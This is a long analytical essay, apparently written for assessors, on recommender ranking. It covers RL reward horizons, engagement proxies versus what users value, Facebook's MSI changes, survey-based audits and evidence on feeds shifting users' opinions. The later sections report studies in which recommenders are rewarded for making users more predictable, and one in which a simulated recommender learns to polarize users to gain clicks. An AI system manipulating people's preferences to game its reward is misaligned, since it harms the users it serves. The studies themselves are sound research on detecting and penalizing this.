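Reinforcement learning can build later outcomes into the score. The reward for a recommendation can include what happens afterwards, usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 so that later events count for less.

Total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If a video's score includes the viewing that follows it, a video that someone watches for two minutes before watching others for twenty can score higher than one they watch for five minutes before leaving. The horizon is how far into the future the score counts viewing. A longer horizon might also reward a ranker for changing its users, which is a separate worry.

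In YouTube's REINFORCE system, the sum covered 4 to 10 hours. This goes well beyond a single video, but it leaves out whether the user is still around next month. The largest gain that Chen and colleagues report is 0.85 percent more viewing time, along with 0.16 percent fewer videos watched. It came from a correction for the fact that YouTube recommends many videos at once. Ordinary training keeps pushing up the probability of the single best video, even when it is already almost certain to appear. The top-K correction multiplies each update by

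K(1 − π)^(K−1)

where π is the video's current probability and K is the number of recommendations, which the engineers set to 16. For a video with a probability of 1 percent, the factor is about 14. At 30 percent, it is less than 0.1, so training turns to other good videos.

Both groups in every test had models with the same 4-to-10-hour reward, so the 0.85 percent doesn't measure the value of a longer horizon. The gains from successive tests can't be added up either. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, each improvement became the baseline for the next.

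Meta has applied the idea to advertising. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a system that uses temporal-difference learning. In this method, a model estimates the total future reward by adding the next reward to its own estimate of everything after that. Training can start before late outcomes arrive, but errors in the later estimates feed into the earlier ones. The system used the estimates to shift an existing recommender's recommendations towards items with higher long-term engagement.

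A recent successor to YouTube's method comes from the Russian company VK. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a retrieval model on public records of music listening. A like earned 1 point, and listening earned up to 0.1, depending on how much of the track the person heard. They summed the points through the end of an unbroken series of recommended tracks, multiplying by 0.9 for each track of delay, so a like ten tracks later counted for about a third as much as an immediate one.

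The main difficulty is that the weight for a series of recommendations is the product of the weights for its steps, so it can become very large in a long series. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, the series gets a weight of 1,024, and a few unusual sessions can dominate the training. YouTube's engineers kept only the first factor and accepted some bias. Matveev and colleagues kept several and got a higher estimated reward than with one. Their model also did better than models trained to predict the next track or the next track the listener would respond well to. These results are estimates from past data and a simulated listener, and a live test could come out differently.

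Matveev and colleagues also argue that Kuaishou's OneRec doesn't optimize long-term reward, although it uses reinforcement learning, because it trains the recommender to agree with a reward model. OneRec-V2 was trained on real viewing instead, but its watch-time reward applied to one video at a time. The use of reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a system optimizes for long-term reward.

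A platform could capture later effects by rewarding its ranker when users come back soon. Almost every user provides a data point by returning or not returning the next day, but it is hard to trace a return to particular videos. Suppose 80 percent of users return the next day, and swapping one of their 400 videos changes that rate by 0.01 percentage points. Detecting the difference directly would take about 256 million people per group. If a new ranker changed the whole day's videos and raised the return rate by half a percentage point, about 100,000 people per group would be enough. Next-day return is therefore much easier to use in the launch loop than in the training loop.

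### Counting observations by delay

An assessor can find these gaps by listing each signal a platform uses, how long it takes to arrive, and how many independent observations of it the platform gets in a month. The table does this for a platform with 400 million daily users who see 400 videos each. It assumes that the platform can run 50 experiments at once and that all of them are the same length.

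| Signal | Delay | One observation | Observations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching or skipping a video | Seconds | One display | 4.8 trillion |
| Returning the next day | One day | One user on one day | 12 billion |
| Still using the app a month later | One month | One user | 400 million |
| Effect of a ranking change within a week | One week | One experiment | About 220 |
| Effect of a ranking change after three months | Three months | One experiment | About 17 |
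| Effect of a ranking change after a year | One year | One experiment | About 4 |
| Response to a kind of video the feed never shows | None arrives | One display | 0 |

The larger counts are upper limits, since one person's responses aren't independent. The counts of experiments are probably too high as well. Few platforms would give all their testing capacity to year-long experiments, and a platform learns less from testing five similar changes than from testing five different ones.

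Which row applies depends on the claim. If a platform's staff say that their ranker predicts what people will watch, the count in the trillions is relevant. If they say that it has learned what keeps people satisfied for a year, the assessor should ask how many year-long experiments they have run and how often their proxy measure correctly predicted the result.

The assessor should also ask how the platform uses each signal. Some signals go into the reward or the value formula, some are used only to decide whether to launch a change, and some appear only in reports. A platform may measure yearly retention carefully and still train its ranker only on signals collected by the end of a session.

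For content the feed rarely shows, the total number of displays across the platform is not detailed enough, since a category can have millions of views from its fans and almost none from anyone else. Counting randomly chosen displays for each category and type of user is more useful. Where that count is close to zero, a low predicted score may mean that those users dislike the category, or only that they have hardly been shown it.

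## Checking whether engagement tracks what users want

Users' responses can be a poor guide to what they wanted, even when the responses arrive within seconds and in enormous numbers. Someone who watches a whole video about a celebrity's divorce and regrets it produces the same watch time as someone who enjoyed it. Their regret doesn't lower the video's score, because the feed correctly predicted that they would watch.

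### How a proxy fails at the top

Platforms can't observe how much users value what they see, so they measure proxies such as watch time and clicks. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* gives the example of early news recommenders, which treated a click on a headline as evidence that the reader valued the article. Clickbait gets clicks even when readers don't value the article. Writers who learn to produce it make the problem worse, but the proxy can fail even if nobody adapts to it, because selecting for clicks favours clickbait that already exists.

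Suppose the response to a video is the sum of its value to the viewer and its pull, meaning anything that gets a response without making the video more worthwhile, such as a cliffhanger. If value and pull are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between response and value is 0.71. The most valuable of 1,000 videos has a value about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The one with the highest response has a value about 2.3 standard deviations above average, so a viewer who is shown it still does well. But its pull is also about 2.3 standard deviations above average, so its response overstates its value far more than a typical video's does.

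Now suppose that 1,000 videos in a pool of a million are bait, with a value 2 below the average and a pull 7 above it. The correlation across the whole pool falls only to 0.69, and a test on random videos could easily miss the change. But bait fills nearly all of the top 15 places, and the average value of those 15 videos drops from 3.1 above the pool's average to 0.2 below it. These numbers are invented. Real feeds could resemble either case, and the correlation across all videos isn't enough to tell which.

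*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, cites an internal Facebook analysis of surveys asking whether posts were good or bad for the world. Respondents rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, "bad for the world" more often than average and "good for the world" less often. This looks like the second case, but reach depends on resharing as well as ranking, and a post can be bad for the world and still be what the viewer wanted. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

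Looking only at posts that users saw can also mislead. If a ranker gives weight to both engagement and quality, a dull post needs high quality to appear, and a low-quality post needs high engagement. Engagement and quality will therefore seem opposed among the posts that appear, even if they are unrelated among all the candidate posts. The workshop participants knew this and still thought that quality and predicted engagement often conflict, most strongly for political and health content.

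### Potato chips and salad

A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the same ambiguity in a feed. Each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a reflective side, system 2, whose preferences the model treats as the user's real ones.

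The user watches one video after another. Each video gives system 2 a value v until it has had enough, and after each one it wants to continue with probability q. Each video also costs W, the worth of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability p, a video hooks system 1, and the user watches the next one automatically, whether or not system 2 is finished. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average,

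Videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos system 2 wanted, and the second covers those the user watched afterwards. System 2 opens the app only if the expected net benefit isn't negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Moreishness p | Videos per session | Net benefit to the user |
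|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user never opens the app) | 0 |

As a platform gradually raises p, sessions get longer until the user abruptly quits. Sessions are longest, at an average of six videos, when the user gains nothing from them. But the user also watches six videos on average when p is 0 and q is 5/6, and the net benefit is then 12. The platform therefore can't tell from session length which kind of content it is serving.

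Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions is not the best for users, there are only two possible reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per video, like a long series of tutorials where a short one would do. They also prove that if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing session length is nearly as good for users as maximizing their benefit directly. The platform in the model cares only about its users' welfare, so any mismatch between engagement and welfare is not due to greed.

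The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but it doesn't estimate p for any real feed. It also assumes that people correctly foresee how a session will go. Someone who underestimates p would keep opening the app even when doing so left them worse off, so the model's outcome is rather optimistic. On the other hand, a user might dispute treating their reflective preferences as the real ones, since a person who says they want documentaries may get more out of comedies.

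Users could try to correct the feed by refusing what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what this requires when there are two kinds of content. Suppose a user watches a tempting video for ten minutes and a video they value more for four. An engagement-maximizing algorithm will favour the video they value more only if they refuse more than 60 percent of the tempting ones. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so only users who plan far enough ahead will find it worthwhile. In the model, adding a button that takes an extra click and only signals disinterest greatly reduces how far ahead they must plan.

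### What Twitter's ranking selected

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and asked them about tweets the platform's ranker had picked for them. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. The questions covered the author's emotions, the reader's emotions, politics, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like this one.

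The table gives the difference between the ranked and time-ordered tweets, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers think worse of their political opponents. But readers felt somewhat happier with the ranked tweets overall.

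The last row gives the direct test of engagement as a proxy for what users want. Users rated ranked tweets slightly higher than time-ordered ones overall, but ranked political tweets lower. If ratings were normally distributed, the average ranked tweet would sit at about the 52nd percentile of time-ordered tweets, and the average ranked political tweet at about the 43rd percentile of time-ordered political tweets. Ranking had a much larger effect on use. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users whom Twitter kept on a time-ordered feed for years saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day. Both results can hold because people can read many more tweets even if each is hardly better. Similarly, Netflix's updated ranker got people to start more titles that were no better on average.

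Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranked feed. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore make their feed both more agreeable and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the one-sidedness mostly went away.

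That re-ranking was exploratory and drew from only twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranker had picked. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The finding about political tweets deserves more confidence because the researchers had planned to test it, but it covers only one platform in one month, before X changed the weights.

### Which responses deserve weight

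Since platforms combine many responses in a value formula, the practical problem is how much each should count. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analyze three properties of a response. Its faithfulness to value is how much more often people give it to an item they value than to one they don't. Its resistance to gaming is how much effort it costs a creator to produce it artificially. Its noise is the error in predicting it, which is larger when the platform has few examples. For users, the best weights follow a simple rule:

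Weight ∝ faithfulness / variance of the prediction

A platform may have good reason to rely mostly on a less faithful response if it can predict that response more precisely. Suppose answers to a survey question are three times as faithful as likes, but predictions of those answers have nine times the variance of predictions of likes. The survey should then get a third of the weight of a like. If the platform collected enough answers to make the two variances equal, the survey should get three times the weight.

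The rule doesn't include how hard a response is to game. In the model, two creators who find a response equally hard to game put the same effort into gaming it, so their efforts cancel out and their ranking stays the same. Gaming then harms only the creators, who waste their effort. But if creators of bad content can game a response more easily, users would presumably be worse off too.

The researchers tried the rule on data about 70 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, using six reactions such as "like", "love" and "angry". They assumed that "love" signals value and measured the faithfulness of the other reactions by their correlation with it. The resulting ranking delivered more value than one using Facebook's own weights, which is unsurprising given how they defined value. It also promoted less misinformation and more reputable websites, which is more informative because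 the rule wasn't designed to do either. The researchers re-ranked past data without personalization, so the test doesn't show how users would have responded.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's weights in that comparison counted every emoji reaction, loving or angry, as five likes. In January 2018, Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that ranking would favour posts that start conversations, and posts from friends and family over those from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result but to find that time more valuable.

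Internal documents add another motive, a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. Metz, a CNN reporter who saw some of the documents, writes that Facebook drew up its plan that December. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the points in the new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI). A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how close the two people were. A quarrel could score as well as a conversation. A later note in the document list in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a plan to stop counting bullying and engagement bait.

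Tests in August 2018 found that time on Facebook had fallen, as Zuckerberg expected, while the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. The evidence on what users thought is mixed. In repeated surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse, but a holdback test that year found 0.5 percent more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the new ranking. The holdback test is better evidence of the new ranking's effect, because people can also be unhappy with their feeds for other reasons. But the gain was tiny, and a 2019 document describes the effects on satisfaction with the feed as barely significant or not significant.

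Facebook made the change to improve well-being, and it tested that too. A survey of 100,000 people, some of whom had kept the old ranking for six months, found no difference in well-being between the two groups, even though the proxy had changed. If the groups were equal in size, the test could reliably detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any benefit was probably very small.

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and that publishers and political parties were making angrier posts to suit the new ranking. One part of the formula raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this part's weight for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff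 proposed extending it to other content, Zuckerberg responded, according to an internal memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore judging the change by its effect on MSI, the metric it was meant to correct. In 2021 the company stopped ranking political posts higher based on predicted comments and shares.

The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that Facebook also cut the angry reaction's weight from five likes to four in 2018, and eventually to zero after data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022). Staff had disagreed about what the reaction meant. In the Washington Post's *Five points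 for anger, one for a 'like'*, one employee argues that posts that provoke anger may be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

Facebook's own tests support the claim that its ranking weights promoted some content it considered harmful. Staff discovered this through surveys and by classifying content. More of the usual engagement data would not have revealed it, since these posts were getting plenty of engagement. A company spokesman fairly denied the broader claim that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, pointing out that some had been growing for decades.

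### The case for engagement

People keep returning to ranked feeds. In the 2020 election experiment, the time-ordered feed reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. A Facebook employee who called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" in a 2018 presentation also thought ranking had made friendships on the platform more superficial.

Return visits are better evidence of value than long sessions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's impulsive side can prolong a session but the reflective side decides whether to start one, so a platform that aims for return visits is relying on a more thoughtful choice. However, a return shows only that the visit seemed worth more than nothing. With the numbers in the table, the user comes back whether the benefit is 4 or 1, and the platform finds out that something is wrong only when the user stops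 coming back.

Only 1 to 10 percent of Twitter users opted out of the ranked feed in 2022. This would be stronger evidence that users want ranking if people often changed settings. In a 2023 lawsuit against Meta, Massachusetts quoted an internal document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72 percent of people turned the option on themselves, but 35 percent left it on when it was the default. Use of a setting may therefore depend more on the default than on what people want.

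Platforms also include measures other than engagement in their ranking formulas, and these can increase engagement in the long run even if they reduce it at first. YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than among users who didn't get the change. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. A month later they were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. In both cases, a platform seeking only engagement would have chosen the higher-quality ranking if it had waited long enough for the results.

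Negative feedback helps too, despite being rare. Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. It trained a model to predict dislikes from signals such as closing a post. When it used these predictions in ranking, people's ratings of posts as worth their time rose by 3.3 percent and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 percent. Some users report or block posts to suppress views they oppose, so platforms limit how much any one person's negative feedback counts.

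### What surveys cost in volume

Asking people about a particular post shows what they value better than any of these signals does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys and trained models to predict each user's answers, so they could include the predictions in the value formula alongside likes and watch time. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

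Surveys provide little data because people don't open an app to fill them in, and they answer less often if the app keeps asking. Suppose the platform with 400 million daily users, who see 400 videos each, asks every user one question a week and gets answers to 5 percent of the questions. It then receives about 2.9 million answers a day, one for every 56,000 videos shown. A typical user answers two or three times a year, which is far too little to learn that person's tastes. Training a feed on these answers alone would bring back the shortage of feedback that swipes and watch time had solved.

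Models can fill some of the gap by learning from similar users and videos. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, close to the rough figure for clicks in the Monolith paper's ad data. A ranker that used only these predictions to pick the best of 1,000 videos would provide about 2 bits of selection, meaning that about one in four randomly chosen videos would do as well as its pick.

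Surveys also need very large samples in the launch loop. Suppose 30 percent of people give the highest satisfaction rating. Reliably detecting a 0.5 percent relative increase in that share, the size of the MSI effect, takes about 1.5 million answers per group. At a 5 percent response rate, the platform would have to survey 30 million people per group.

A survey's wording matters as much as the number of answers. Nearly every post is worth someone's time, so on a five-point scale people mostly choose 4 or 5. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, up to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently depending on whether a survey asks if a post makes them angry or if it would make others angry. A platform can try several wordings and keep the one that supports a decision it has already made.

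Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to give regular feedback. If 10,000 people rated 20 videos a day, each would give 7,300 ratings a year, enough for a model to learn individual tastes and how they change. But paid panel members may differ from other users. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a related experiment in which outside researchers and Meta employees use volunteers' feedback to adapt their Facebook feeds over several months.

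### Checking the top of the ranking

Auditing a personal feed can take fewer survey responses than training one. An assessor should ask the platform to survey users about a random sample of the items they saw, preferably the next day, when the impulse to keep watching has passed. The survey should also cover some items drawn at random from the pool the ranker chooses from, because using only items the ranker selected can distort the measured relationship between engagement and value.

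The assessor can then group the answers by the score the ranker gave each item, with separate groups for the top 10 percent, the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent of the pool. If engagement tracks what users want, the share of people who are glad they saw an item should keep rising with the score. A share that levels off suggests that stronger selection on engagement brings users no further benefit, and a share that falls suggests that the highest scores are going to bait. Estimating each share to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 answers. Ten score groups in each of 20 subjects would need 480,000 answers, which the platform in the example collects in about four hours, although the highest groups would need oversampling. Separating the subjects matters because an average over all of them would have hidden the political tweets that Twitter's users didn't want.

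The platform can use the same survey to ask users how long they had meant to stay. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users watch an average of p/(1 − p) more videos than they wanted, where p is the content's moreishness. If someone wanted two videos and watched six, the implied moreishness is 0.8. The platform should also compare satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and a launch that lengthens sessions may mostly be adding time that people regret.

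## Testing whether the feed changes people or only matches them

The tests so far treat what users want as fixed, but a feed could also raise engagement by changing what they want. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that feeds already do this. He writes that the way to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in Zach Groff, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, 2021). A feed can choose better for users whose reactions it can predict. Russell adds that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so a system that maximizes clicks would push users towards extremes.

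The argument doesn't require software to understand politics or intend anything. Suppose a user clicks half of the posts a feed picks for them, but would click 90 percent if they cared about only one topic. Suppose also that seeing ten posts on that topic would narrow their interests this way, though they would click only three of the ten. The feed would lose two clicks on those ten posts and then gain an average of 0.4 clicks on each later one, so it would make up the loss after five more posts.

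Whether a ranker would find this strategy depends on how far ahead its score reaches. Let k be the number of posts the change takes, c the clicks lost on each of them and g the clicks gained on each later post. If the score discounts later clicks by a factor γ per post, and the user keeps scrolling indefinitely, changing the user pays when

γᵏ > c / (c + g)

With the numbers above, γ must exceed 0.896. The value of 0.9 that VK's engineers used for music would be just high enough. If the change took 400 posts, about a day's viewing for a keen user, γ would have to exceed 0.997. A ranker that scores only the next response has a γ of zero and would never choose the strategy.

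A preference shift is a lasting change that the feed causes in what a user likes or believes. A feed that only matches people finds what they already like and causes no such shift. A shift can be a side effect, meaning the ranker would have shown the same posts even if they changed nobody. Russell describes a stronger case, selected influence, in which training or testing favours certain recommendations because the shift they cause raises later engagement.

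### Doubts about the claim

Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but doubted that current ones do. Groff argued that people are hard to change, so any gain in predictability from changing them would probably be small compared with the random noise in clicks and with the gain from showing people what they already want. Groff also pointed out that a feed can make someone's clicks more predictable without changing their preferences, for example by introducing them to a channel whose later videos they then watch. A commenter replied that information and preferences are hard to separate, citing opinions on abortion as an example.

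Another commenter suggested a useful test, which is to ask whether training would still produce a ranker that shows many extreme political posts if those posts did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because such posts get clicks immediately. In that case the change in users, however large, doesn't explain why the ranker shows the posts. Selected influence and side effects lead to different feeds only where a ranker must give up some engagement now to get more later, as in the ten-post example.

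Shah found the evidence of harm thin, but wrote that the people he had met who had studied recommenders in depth saw problems other than the addiction and filter bubbles that people usually worry about. In the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's essay, he also argued that most systems trained with reinforcement learning are better described as repeating what worked before than as planning.

That description seems right for most recommenders, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a system that repeats what worked can learn a strategy that changes users if its score credits earlier recommendations for later clicks. Some systems already use rewards that cover several hours. Groff's point about noise is the better objection, because one recommendation's effect on later clicks becomes very hard to detect after a few days.

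### Selection outside the training loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how learners could be rewarded for changing their users even when each is trained to maximize only its current score. A system that predicts clicks could become more accurate by making people more predictable or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Training on the current score alone gives a learner no incentive to do either, because a change in the audience can improve only later scores. But engineers also choose among learners, and they may take later scores into account, which could favor learners that change the audience.

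To test this, the researchers used population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In one test, each learner repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowered the next round's score by a full point. A learner that always defected therefore lost half a point per round, while one that always cooperated scored zero.

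Learners that counted only the current round nearly always defected under ordinary training, as they should. With population-based training and a large population, they often cooperated, even though each copy still learned by the same rule. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better when the outer process compared them, so it made more of them.

Cooperation sometimes appeared without any outer process. In three of five runs, a standard method called Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time, even though it was set to ignore all future rewards. This is probably because a learner that seldom changes its action mostly gets data on cooperation after cooperation, which earns nothing, and defection after defection, which loses half a point, so cooperation looks better than it is in a single round. A feed's logs contain similar correlations, because the people who get many political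 posts today mostly got them last month too. Scoring only the next response is therefore not a complete safeguard.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, using population-based training to compare 20 copies every ten steps on how accurately they predicted clicks. This training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of users faster. These larger shifts appeared only in recommenders that were already more than 60 percent accurate. But the researchers built the shifts into the simulation, where seeing a topic at the top of the page always raises interest in it. They showed that an outer process can reward such shifts where they exist, but didn't estimate how easily real readers change.

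A platform's launch loop resembles this outer process. A week-long test credits each ranker with everything its users do that week, including behaviour that the ranker's earlier recommendations changed. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) also counts A/B testing among the ways a company can benefit from steering people. But the launch loop is a much weaker selector than population-based training. It compares a few rankers designed by engineers instead of repeatedly copying the best parameters, and it gives no credit for changes in behaviour that take longer than the test.

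### Simulated users who change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, an assumption taken from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users engage more with items closer to their own direction. Users choose less randomly when their tastes lie in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from users whose tastes have moved there.

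Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders on total engagement, on how well the items users chose matched their initial tastes, and on how well those items matched the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
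| Scores long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Scoring the recommender on long-term engagement raised engagement by 31 percent, but users ended up choosing things that had no value to them by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but by less. In this simulation, a shift can therefore occur as a side effect, and a longer horizon makes it larger.

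Training on all three scores largely prevented the shift, but it reduced engagement by 30 percent compared with the unrestricted long-term recommender and by 8 percent compared with the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a platform that launches changes for a gain of a tenth of a percent is unlikely to accept either loss.

A platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to estimate them. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how tastes would change under a recommender not yet deployed. The predictions were good enough to rank the recommenders correctly and to train the restricted one. However, the method needs a reliable rule linking tastes to choices, which nobody has for real users. Treating random recommendations as the natural course of someone's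 tastes is also debatable, since it would count a welcome new hobby against the feed. The researchers say that they chose a setting in which the incentive would show, and that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence happens in practice.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) is about political recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans first drew a causal diagram in which a recommendation changes a user's opinions, the opinions change later clicks, and the clicks earn reward. Wherever that path exists and a change in opinion raises reward, a recommender with a long enough horizon could learn to use it. This is a formal argument about what is possible, and they state that a given recommender may never learn to do so.

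They then trained a recommender on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more loyal to their own, loosely following an experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to infer their politics, then showed mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and left-wing posts in the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use this strategy on the centrist.

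This strategy yields a modest gain of at most about three clicks in 30 posts. The strongly left-wing user initially clicks 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones, so showing seven or eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.3 clicks. If those posts raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post to the simulation's cap of 75 percent, the last 15 posts bring in about 5.3 extra clicks. The simulated user also can't leave during the quarter of the posts they dislike.

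A simple alternative, which recommended ten posts at random and then stuck to the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The similar reward also suggests that the incentive to polarize was weak. With enough training, Q-learning will find even a small advantage in a tiny, noise-free model of the world, but a platform with noisy data might never detect it.

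### Switching X's ranking on and off

The best evidence on how real people change comes from X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023, when X's users could choose between a ranked and a time-ordered feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and about 85 percent said they had mostly or always done so. X was not involved. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

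The study assigned people to feeds regardless of which one they had used before, so it produced two experiments. In one, 1,206 participants had been using the time-ordered feed, and about half of them switched to the ranked one. In the other, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed, and about half of them switched to the time-ordered one. The table gives the effects of switching, in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the same feed.

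| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes above, combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

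All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off is. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. On single questions, people who switched the ranking on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations of Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. For people who switched it off, the results rule out a move in the liberal direction of more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

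Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their time-ordered and ranked feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the time-ordered feed and 17.1 percent of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32 and 33 percent. The share of posts by political activists was 21.5 percent in the time-ordered feed and 27.3 percent in the ranked one, while the share by news organizations was 26.7 percent in the time-ordered feed and 11.3 percent in the ranked one.

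Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists, an increase of 0.18 standard deviations. If they had returned to the time-ordered feed at the end, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never left it. Participants who switched the ranking off mostly kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts from accounts the ranking had led them to.

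This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The researchers didn't switch the ranking on and then off again for any participant, so the lasting effect is inferred from two different groups. Those who had chosen the time-ordered feed were slightly older, better educated and more frequent users of X. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in personality. The data on followed accounts cover only 556 of the 1,206. The final survey came at the end of the seven weeks, while people were still on their assigned feeds, so it can't show how long the new opinions lasted.

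### The null results elsewhere

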